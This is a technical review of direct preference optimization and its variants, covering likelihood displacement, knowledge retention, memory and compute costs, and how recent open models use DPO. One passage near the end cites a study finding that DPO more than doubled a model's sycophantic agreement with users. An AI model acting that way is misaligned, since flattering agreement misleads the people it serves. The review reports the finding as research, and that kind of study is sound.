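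Lowering the rejected answer's log-probability is an easier way to widen the gap than raising the chosen answer's, because a log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. A chosen answer that starts at −50 can add at most 50 to the gap, and only if its probability reaches 1. This fits Yuan's finding that at least 96% of the margin came from the rejected answers.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *3D-Properties*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves and find that the derivative for the rejected answer is larger than the one for the chosen answer by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$. If the rejected answer is a thousand times less probable than the chosen one, its derivative is a thousand times larger. They conclude that DPO degrades into suppressing rejected answers and loses control over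 the probability of chosen ones.

The algebra is correct, but the imbalance comes from the choice of variable. The two derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, and both approach zero as the gap grows.

Their toy experiment is better evidence. A small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts, and two of the ten never appeared in any preference pair. During 2,000 passes of DPO, the average probability of the preferred responses rose at first and then declined, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

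### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name *likelihood displacement* to cases where the preference loss falls but the chosen answers become less probable. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

To test whether the chosen response can lose probability even without a large dataset or long answers, they had each model respond to a statement with a single token indicating agreement or disagreement. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

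| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

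When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen token, which does little harm, but when they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The cause is the way a model scores tokens. Its last layer turns the prompt into a vector $h$, and each token's score is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector. Real vectors have thousands of components, but suppose for illustration that they have only one, and that the token vectors are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes $h$ in the direction $-1 - (-2) = +1$, which is the direction of "Yes". If the probabilities start at 5% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 10% for "Never", then moving $h$ by 2 units changes them to 76%, 24% and 0.4%. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598 at $\beta = 0.1$ because "No" has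 become more probable relative to "Never", even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

For answers of many tokens, the overlap depends on the vectors that the model computes along the way. Razin and colleagues add up these hidden vectors over each answer, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and define a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is high when the rejected answer's vectors point strongly in the same direction as the chosen answer's. To test the score, training was run separately on groups of 512 preference pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, but became more probable in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other predicted almost none of these changes.

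The most worrying result in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" comes from safety training. Two chat models that already refused most unsafe prompts each generated two answers per prompt, and refusals were marked as preferred. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to increase refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training on a model's own answers therefore does not by itself prevent likelihood displacement (a drop in the probability of preferred answers).

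Razin and colleagues measured refusals, not facts, but a fact could be displaced in the same way. If two answers both state it correctly and differ only in tone, training on the pair does nothing to keep the shared content probable. Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary preference training, since DPO often improves results on general benchmarks.

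A related effect can occur even when the answers are not similar. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls it the squeezing effect and attributes it to the negative gradient on the rejected answer. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down only the last. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and its gradient raises each of the other tokens' scores in proportion to that token's current probability. After one large step (step size 1), the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained about ten, mostly from the two middle tokens, which had not been rejected.

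If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position and the model can adjust each score freely, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this effect exactly. But in long answers the two texts soon diverge, and DPO then pushes down the rejected answer's tokens in contexts where no chosen token is pushed up to offset the change. The model also uses the affected weights in all other contexts. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the results include falling log-probabilities for both answers and a greater tendency to repeat phrases.

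A model could plausibly lose knowledge this way without any new fact replacing the old one. A correct answer that was the model's second choice becomes less likely to be sampled, while its first choice, right or wrong, becomes more likely. However, none of these experiments directly tested stored facts.

### What other losses hold in place

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) finds that diverse preference objectives share the same local update directions and differ only in the weights on those directions. Every loss pushes the likelihood of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with some weight on each. The useful differences are when those weights shrink and whether they ever change sign.

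**Identity preference optimization (IPO)** replaces the logistic curve with a square:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(g - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO gives the gap a target, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the gap grows beyond the target, the gradient reverses and narrows it, which DPO's gradient does not do. This correction applies only to the gap, so both answers can still lose probability together.

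**Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)** needs no pairs. It takes single answers with a label of good or bad, and compares each answer's log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ with a baseline $\kappa$, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference:

$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \lambda_1\,\sigma\big(\beta(\kappa - \Delta(y))\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_2\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y) - \kappa)\big)$$

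The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the good and bad examples. A good answer that loses probability now raises the loss even if a bad one loses more. This protection weakens as the good answer's probability falls further, because the loss curve flattens at both ends. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0$, the upward push on a good answer with a log-ratio of −30 is less than a fifth of the push at a log-ratio of 0.

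**DPO with a retention term** adds ordinary SFT on the chosen answer, with a coefficient $\alpha$ and usually an average over the answer's $|y_w|$ tokens:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The extra term continues to push up the probability of the chosen answer after the effect of the DPO term has faded. It does this by training the model to imitate that answer, which does not necessarily keep the model near its starting point. The variant DPO-positive (DPOP) comes closer to doing so, because its penalty applies only when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model.

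The next table applies these losses to the three earlier cases, each with a gap of 10. The values use $\beta = 0.1$, a KTO baseline of 0 with weights of 1, and a retention coefficient of 1 for a 100-token answer. The last column leaves out a constant that is the same in every row.

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | DPO | IPO | KTO | DPO with retention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −8 | 0.313 | 25 | 0.760 | 0.293 |
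| −2, −12 | 0.313 | 25 | 0.781 | 0.333 |
| −30, −40 | 0.313 | 25 | 0.971 | 0.613 |

DPO and IPO can't tell the rows apart. KTO and the retention term can, though they barely distinguish the first row from the second.

**Simple preference optimization (SimPO)** drops the reference model, which also saves memory. It compares the average log-probability per token and asks for a lead of $\gamma$:

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

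**Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO)** has no reference model either. It combines SFT on the chosen answer with a penalty based on odds:

$$\ell_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big), \qquad p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

A loss without a reference model does not measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. SimPO pushes equally hard on a model that started with a given probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers and on one that moved a long way to reach it. Only the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of steps keep the model close to where it began. ORPO's SFT term keeps the probability of the chosen answer from falling, but it pulls the model towards the dataset, regardless of where the model started.

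Dropping the reference model also has an advantage. DPO measures the gap between the two answers relative to the reference, so the loss can be low while the rejected answer is still more probable than the chosen one. If the rejected answer is $e^{20}$ times as probable under the reference model, a margin of 1.0 at $\beta = 0.1$ still leaves it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable under the trained model. SimPO compares the current probabilities, so it would keep raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) keeps the reference model and adds an extra margin to the DPO loss, which is larger for pairs in which both answers are improbable under the reference.

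Guo and colleagues argue that one can fix underdetermination without adding an imitation term, which they think may compromise the aim of alignment. They show that if DPO could average over every possible answer, its loss would split into two parts. One part raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how often people prefer it. The other is a regularizer that compares all possible answers with one another and is lowest only when the trained model equals the reference. In practice, DPO estimates this regularizer from the labelled answers alone, so it measures only the gap between them.

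PRO groups all the unlabelled answers to a prompt into a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers, which takes almost no computation. For long answers, that probability is close to 1 under both the trained model and the reference model, so its log-ratio is close to 0 and gives the labelled answers a fixed point of comparison. But PRO can't distinguish between the answers within the hyper response, so the loss would not change if probability moved from a correct unlabelled answer to a false one.

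Newer work tries to limit displacement in other ways. *C2-DPO* (Asadi et al., 2026) constrains how much probability can move between the two answers and all other answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano et al., 2026) derives a condition that a loss must satisfy to prevent displacement, and introduces SquaredPO, a loss that satisfies it. The paper reports that SquaredPO has stronger theoretical guarantees than DPO and performs competitively in practice.

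Like the KL penalty in RLHF, all these anchors act only on prompts in the preference set. The choice of loss affects the model's other knowledge only through the size and direction of the weight changes. Only experiments can determine whether this effect is large.

### Does the choice of loss matter?

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared about 240 training runs that used the same code, data pipeline and model family. The runs started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems for the methods that learn from stored data.

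| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | not run | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |

SimPO ranked last at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to scale. The largest model was trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, but LoRA runs at 3 billion parameters suggest that the switch to LoRA did not cause the reversal.

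But much of the pattern reflects answer format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.69% when the scoring program required the exact format and 62.9% under a looser rule, so the scores in that column are a poor measure of mathematical ability. At 7 billion parameters, the looser rule lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raised SFT's by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, almost eliminating SimPO's lead of more than nine points.

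The settings probably hurt SimPO at the smaller sizes. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the average log-probability per token must differ by 5 to reach the target margin. On average, a token of the chosen answer would have to be about 150 times as probable as a token of the rejected one. SimPO normally uses a $\beta$ of 2 or more, so its poor results may come more from this setting than from removing the reference model.

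Li also trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about 1 point, compared with about 50 for using a larger model, and recommends plain DPO.

The data are too weak to support the conclusion that the typical difference is 1 point. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO and DPOP scored 3.9 above it, with uncorrected p-values of 0.013 and 0.019, and the test could not confirm even these differences. Both losses help keep the probability of the chosen answer from falling, and SFT alone did better than DPO at this size, so it would not be surprising if imitating correct solutions really helped.

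A software bug makes the statistics harder to trust. It fed the data in the same order regardless of the seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses in all five runs, so those runs were hardly independent. Li found and fixed the bug, then retrained five methods with three seeds each. In the new runs, IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points, with standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.6. The choice of loss apparently did affect performance on the task the models were trained on, though less than model size did.

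Outside that task it hardly mattered. Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on three general benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The untrained model averaged 59.30%. The trained ones, including one that used reinforcement learning, averaged between 59.01% and 59.48%, a spread of 0.47 points. At 7 billion parameters the spread was 0.71 points. Even on MATH, a harder mathematics test, the smaller models differed by only 0.54 points.

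Li takes this to mean that none of the methods harms general abilities. The result is good evidence that a short course of preference training on mathematics need not do much harm to them, whichever of these losses a developer uses, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge retention. ARC-Challenge requires some science, but HellaSwag and WinoGrande mostly test common sense, and none of the three tests factual recall thoroughly. Li also compared only average scores, which can hide declines. And the training was light, with three passes over 400 small batches at a learning rate of one millionth, so the weights may have moved too little for the choice of loss to make much difference.

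*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), on broader preference data and found one large difference. The study trained three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data. Another language model graded the results out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks.

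| Model | Before | DPO | KTO | SimPO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 | 6.62 | 2.12 | 6.23 | 6.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.28 | 7.33 | 5.41 | 7.37 | 7.35 |

Apart from ORPO, every method stayed within 0.3 points of the original model. ORPO badly damaged Llama in all eight task categories and seriously harmed Qwen, but left SmolLM almost unchanged. The lack of a reference model can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO doesn't have one either and gave Llama its best score. Only one model was trained for each combination of method and base model, so an unsuitable learning rate or coefficient could account for the collapse. The result does show that a loss can do well in one comparison, as ORPO did in Li's, and fail in another.

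Sinha and colleagues mainly studied changes inside the models. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one using only the model's internal vectors. The probes did better after KTO and GRPO, about the same after PPO and SimPO, and worse after DPO and ORPO on Llama and Qwen. Further analysis linked DPO to a rotation of features that the original and trained models share, and ORPO to a weakening of features relevant to preferences.

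So losses that produce similar scores can change a model's internals in different ways. The probes tested for information about which answer people prefer. No one tested whether stored facts had become harder to recover, so the probe results don't measure forgetting. DPO lowered probe performance on Llama and Qwen, but both models' MT-Bench scores rose slightly.

The settings within a single loss may matter as much as the choice between losses. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, ran DPO on three 7-billion-parameter base models at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1, then used small sets of fixed questions to measure how much more probable the correct continuation was than the wrong one. For LLaMA-2-7B, runs with higher reward margins scored lower on logic (correlation −0.91), and the run with the highest margin was among the worst.

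This result is a useful warning against treating the margin as a measure of quality, and it agrees with Yuan's finding that the margin rose whether or not a task collapsed. It is weak evidence of a general conflict between preference training and reasoning, because the logic score averages only three questions and the correlation for Mistral-7B was +0.27. Pollanen also describes LLaMA's logic as frozen across the range of $\beta$, so the strong correlation probably reflects a small but regular change.

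In the RLHF objective, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, although Pollanen treats it as more "alignment pressure". Mistral's final margin was 1.4 at the smallest $\beta$ and 8.3 at the largest. If those figures include the factor $\beta$, as DPO software usually records them, dividing by $\beta$ gives gaps between log-ratios of about 2,800 and 83. The run with the smallest $\beta$ would then have moved much further from its starting point than the run with the largest.

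Pollanen's last experiment tests whether damage from a higher $\beta$ persists after $\beta$ is lowered. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$, and a second trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Over five seeds, the first group averaged +0.29 on logic and the second −0.12, and the second group also did worse on format. Pollanen concludes that the higher $\beta$ does lasting harm. But the second group also trained for twice as long, which could have caused the same decline. A third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have separated the two explanations.

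## What preference training costs to run

In Li's tests, the various losses had almost the same effect on a model's general abilities. Where that holds, a developer can choose among them by cost. But cost covers several quantities, and a method can save on one while using more of another:

- accelerator memory, which determines how many GPUs a run needs
- computation per training step
- time spent generating answers, for methods that train on fresh ones
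- the number of preference pairs
- the cost of labels, from people or from a judge model
- the number of tuning runs it takes to find good settings

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that a SimPO run took about 20% less time than a plain DPO run. They searched two values of $\beta$, six of $\gamma$ and four learning rates for SimPO, and three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for DPO. Trying every combination would take 48 SimPO runs and 12 DPO runs, so SimPO would take more than three times as long to tune despite its shorter runs.

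A training method with slower steps can use less compute overall if it needs fewer of them. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) reports an example from distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of other models. The new method ran an extra model at each step, so its steps took 252 seconds instead of 198. But it beat the standard method's best score within 100 steps, while the standard method needed 195 steps to reach that score. On four H100 GPUs, the new method used 28.0 GPU-hours and the standard method used 42.9.

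### Models in memory

PPO uses four models: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model. The value model predicts the final reward from a partly written answer, and PPO uses this prediction to measure whether the rest of the answer went better or worse than expected. PPO trains the policy and the value model and keeps the other two frozen.

GRPO drops the value model and instead samples several answers to each prompt, comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of the first answer with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of each of the others with a weight of 0.25. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and SimPO and ORPO need only the policy.

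If each model has 7 billion parameters and training updates all the weights with Adam, the usual optimizer, a trained model needs roughly 112 GB of memory and a frozen one 14 GB. Each trained weight takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen weight takes 2 bytes.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
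|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 252 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB |
| GRPO with no KL penalty and a program as checker | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| SimPO, ORPO | Policy | None | 112 GB |

The totals exclude activations (the intermediate results that training stores for the backward pass) and the memory that only PPO and GRPO need for generating answers. Even the smallest total exceeds the 80 GB of a standard H100, so developers split training across several GPUs.

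On these assumptions, the reference model takes up 11% of DPO's memory. Meng and colleagues measured a memory saving of about 10% for SimPO, with an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Roitman puts the saving for a 70-billion-parameter model at 70 to 140 GB, compared with the 1,120 GB that training such a model would take by the same arithmetic.

The saving in computation is also smaller than the number of forward passes suggests. DPO needs four forward passes per pair, one for each answer through each of two models, while ORPO needs two (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024, *ORPO*). But both methods also need a backward pass for each answer, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Counting a forward pass as 1 unit, DPO uses 8 units per pair and a reference-free loss uses 6. This saving of 25% is close to the 20% that Meng and colleagues measured.

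A method that uses less compute per step can still use more over a full training run. Hong and colleagues trained their ORPO models for ten passes over the data and kept the best checkpoint. Their DPO models had one pass of SFT and three of DPO. By the same count, ORPO used 60 units per pair and the DPO pipeline used 27.

Dropping the reference model had no consistent effect on knowledge in tests by Meng and colleagues. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B that initially scored 60.1 on MMLU scored 58.5 after DPO, 59.2 after SimPO and 63.2 after ORPO. Its GSM8K mathematics score rose from 28.1 to 42.2 after ORPO but fell to about 22 after DPO and SimPO. When training started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, MMLU hardly changed under any of the three methods. DPO kept that model's GSM8K score at 40, while SimPO and ORPO lowered it by 4 to 5 points.

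### Storing the reference values

In ordinary DPO, neither the reference model nor the preference pairs change during training. The loss needs only two numbers per pair from the reference model, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A developer can therefore compute them once, save them, and remove the reference model from memory before training begins. For 100,000 pairs, the saved numbers take up less than a megabyte.

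DPO then needs the same 112 GB as SimPO. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if the reference passes run separately, but say this was not standard practice. Lambert recommends storing the values and says this cuts peak memory by about 50%. That figure fits a setup where two copies of the weights take up nearly all the memory. When training updates every weight, the estimate above gives a reduction of 11%.

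Storing the reference model's values saves computation only if the developer uses them more than once, because a single pass over the data requires the same reference-model computation either way. The values don't depend on $\beta$ or the learning rate, so every run in a hyperparameter search can share them. Twelve single-pass DPO runs use 96 units of computation per pair if the reference model runs each time and 74 if the values are stored. Twelve SimPO runs use 72.

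Scoring the training answers with the starting model in advance lets a developer keep DPO's comparison to that model with almost no extra compute, so efficiency is a weak reason to choose a reference-free loss. This doesn't work when training generates new answers, because they can't be scored before they exist.

### Computing the prompt once

Standard DPO code processes the prompt twice, once with each answer. The repetition is unnecessary because a token in these models can be influenced only by the tokens before it, so the computation for the prompt is the same both times.

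Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, put the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer into one sequence. A mask prevents the rejected answer from drawing on the chosen one, and both answers carry the position numbers they would have had directly after the prompt. The log-probabilities come out the same as before. If the prompt has $p$ tokens and each answer has $c$, the number of tokens falls from $2(p+c)$ to $p+2c$, so the best possible speed-up is

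$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

This gives 1.33 when the prompt and answer are equally long and 1.8 when the prompt is eight times as long as the answer, and the value can never exceed 2.

Wang and Hegde timed the method on eight H100s. They also tested it with packing, which joins several short examples into one long sequence so the GPU spends less time on padding. The ideal speed-up in the table is the formula's result for each dataset's median ratio of prompt to answer. The last column compares packing plus sharing with packing alone.

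| Dataset | Median tokens | Prompt ÷ answer | Ideal | Measured | Measured with packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | 409 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Capybara (long chats) | 1,160 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| HH-RLHF (chats) | 186 | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath-DPO (mathematics) | 872 | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Tulu-HelpSteer (chat) | 775 | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
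| TLDR (summaries) | 416 | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

Short examples fall well below the ideal because fixed overheads, such as reading the weights from memory, take up more of the time. Packing helps with short examples, and it often gave a larger gain than prompt sharing. On HH-RLHF, packing alone raised the speed from 34 to 110 pairs per second, and adding prompt sharing raised it to 155. Neither technique changes what the loss measures, so they shouldn't affect how much the model forgets.

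### LoRA

Most of the 112 GB in the estimate goes on gradients and optimizer data for weights in training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights. Beside a weight matrix $W$ it places two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the layer computes with

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scaling constant. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold only 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

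$B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at first. Training computes gradients only for $A$ and $B$. After training, the developer can add $s\,BA$ to $W$ so that the finished model runs as fast as the original.

Adding rank-16 matrices beside every large weight matrix gives a typical 7-billion-parameter model about 40 million trainable weights. These take 0.6 GB at 16 bytes each, and the frozen weights take 14 GB. DPO needs no second copy of the model for the reference, because switching off the added matrices restores the reference model. DPO's total memory use, excluding activations, falls from 126 GB to under 15 GB. QLoRA stores the frozen weights in about 4 bits each, which reduces their size to about 3.5 GB.

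LoRA's saving in time is much smaller. Each training step still runs every token through the whole model and propagates the error back through it. LoRA skips only computing gradients for the frozen weights, which is roughly a third of the step's usual work.

Developers use LoRA on very large models too. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train rank-32 matrices on a 120-billion-parameter model. The model gained between 4.5 and 13.8 points on twelve headline benchmarks.

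### Does LoRA limit forgetting?

Training fewer weights does not necessarily protect the knowledge stored in the rest. A low-rank update can change each matrix in only a few directions, which rules out many kinds of damage, but the rank doesn't limit the size of the change. When Palit and colleagues trained a model on new facts, removing a single dominant direction from the update to each matrix restored most of the old facts. A rank-1 LoRA can change each matrix in one direction, so even it could make an update of this kind.

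*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports more than 300 experiments with LoRA and QLoRA, all on a single 40 GB GPU. The DPO runs used rank 16 and 700 steps of 16 examples each. The table gives MMLU accuracy for two versions of Mistral 7B. Each range covers the results of training on harmless answers, helpful answers and a mix of both.

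| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 59.0 | 57.5–58.9 | 59.0–59.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 53.5 | 51.8–51.9 | 52.9–53.5 |

DPO with LoRA barely changed average knowledge scores. SFT did slightly worse, but it used a higher rank and learning rate, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, every run used LoRA or QLoRA. Without matching runs that train all the weights, we cannot tell whether LoRA protected the MMLU scores or whether such a short DPO run would have been harmless anyway. Meng and colleagues also saw little change in MMLU after DPO.

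LoRA didn't protect everything. In the same study, a classifier scored the models' replies to toxic prompts, with higher scores being better. The score was 1.3 for the base model, −3.7 after DPO on harmless answers and about −9.4 after DPO on helpful ones, while MMLU scores didn't change. The score on Yuan's routing task also fell by 30 points, although training updated only 0.034% of the weights.

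The evidence here supports using LoRA to save memory, but not relying on it to preserve knowledge. To test properly whether it preserves knowledge, researchers would need to train one model on the same pairs with and without LoRA, stop both versions at the same gain in preference, and count the questions that each could no longer answer correctly.

### Generating and judging answers

DPO trains on existing answers, so the model can process all their tokens in parallel. PPO and GRPO require the model to generate new answers one token at a time, which usually accounts for most of the running cost.

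In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a typical step in the main stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took 462 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model, including 373 seconds of generation. For the 30-billion-parameter model, generation took 770 of 889 seconds. That model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit, and the step could not finish until those were generated. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, compared with 327 for further pretraining, SFT and preference optimization combined.

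*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of fully open models, describes a similar imbalance. In one typical run, a step took 1,000 seconds, of which weight updates took only 125. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers gave 20 nodes to generation and 8 to training, and the training nodes were still idle 75% of the time. The developers cut a run from 15 days to 6 by letting generation continue while new weights arrived and by immediately filling each free slot with a new prompt.

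The report's figures also allow a rough comparison of training stages for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The SFT search ran four 256-GPU jobs for 36 hours, using about 36,900 GPU-hours. The DPO search took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job. If it also ran four jobs, it used about 4,600 GPU-hours, which would cost around $9,000 at the report's price of $2 per GPU-hour. A later extension of the reinforcement learning ran for 21 days on 224 GPUs, using about 112,900 GPU-hours at a cost of about $226,000.

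When no program can check the answers, judging them adds to the compute. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter model as a generative reward model, which reasons in writing before it gives a score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge of this kind to compare every pair of answers to a prompt, which would take 120 comparisons for 16 answers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the judge instead compares each answer with one fixed answer from another model, which would take 16 comparisons for the same number of answers. NVIDIA also trained this judge to reason more briefly.

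DPO avoids generation during training, but someone still has to produce and label the response pairs. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) collected 221,866 human comparisons for *ChatGLM-RLHF*. If each comparison took two minutes, the labeling would have taken about 7,400 hours. The PPO run for their 32-billion-parameter model used 64 to 128 A100 GPUs for two to three days, so the labels may well have cost more than the computation.

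Olmo 3's developers found a much cheaper source of labels. They took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so they needed no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO data contain 125,000 of these heuristic pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged and 10,000 longer conversations. The study found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what users say) more than doubled after DPO. Training on the heuristic pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on the judged pairs alone.

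### What open models use now

Several recent open models use DPO as a short stage before reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 goes from SFT to DPO to a form of GRPO without a KL penalty. *Thomson* (2026) has two DPO stages, the second with texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and adds an SFT component to the loss instead of running a separate SFT stage. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) had one pass of DPO after distillation, with each answer's reward divided by its length, and then alternated between reinforcement learning and SFT. All three use DPO rather than SimPO or ORPO, which makes sense if the reference model takes so few resources to run.

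For Olmo 3, the DPO stage seems to have been worth its small cost. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each row is a single run, and the runs that include reinforcement learning (RL) use 1,000 steps of it. The average covers ten benchmarks, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

| Training | Average | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
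| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 77.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 |

DPO raised the average by 2.6 points and left MMLU unchanged, but lowered IFEval by 2 points, which reinforcement learning more than restored. On an earlier checkpoint, the developers also tried SFT on only the chosen answers from the DPO pairs. MMLU fell from 76.1 to 72.6 and the average from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the full pairs did less harm to the model's knowledge in this case, lowering MMLU only to 75.5, and it raised the average to 72.9.

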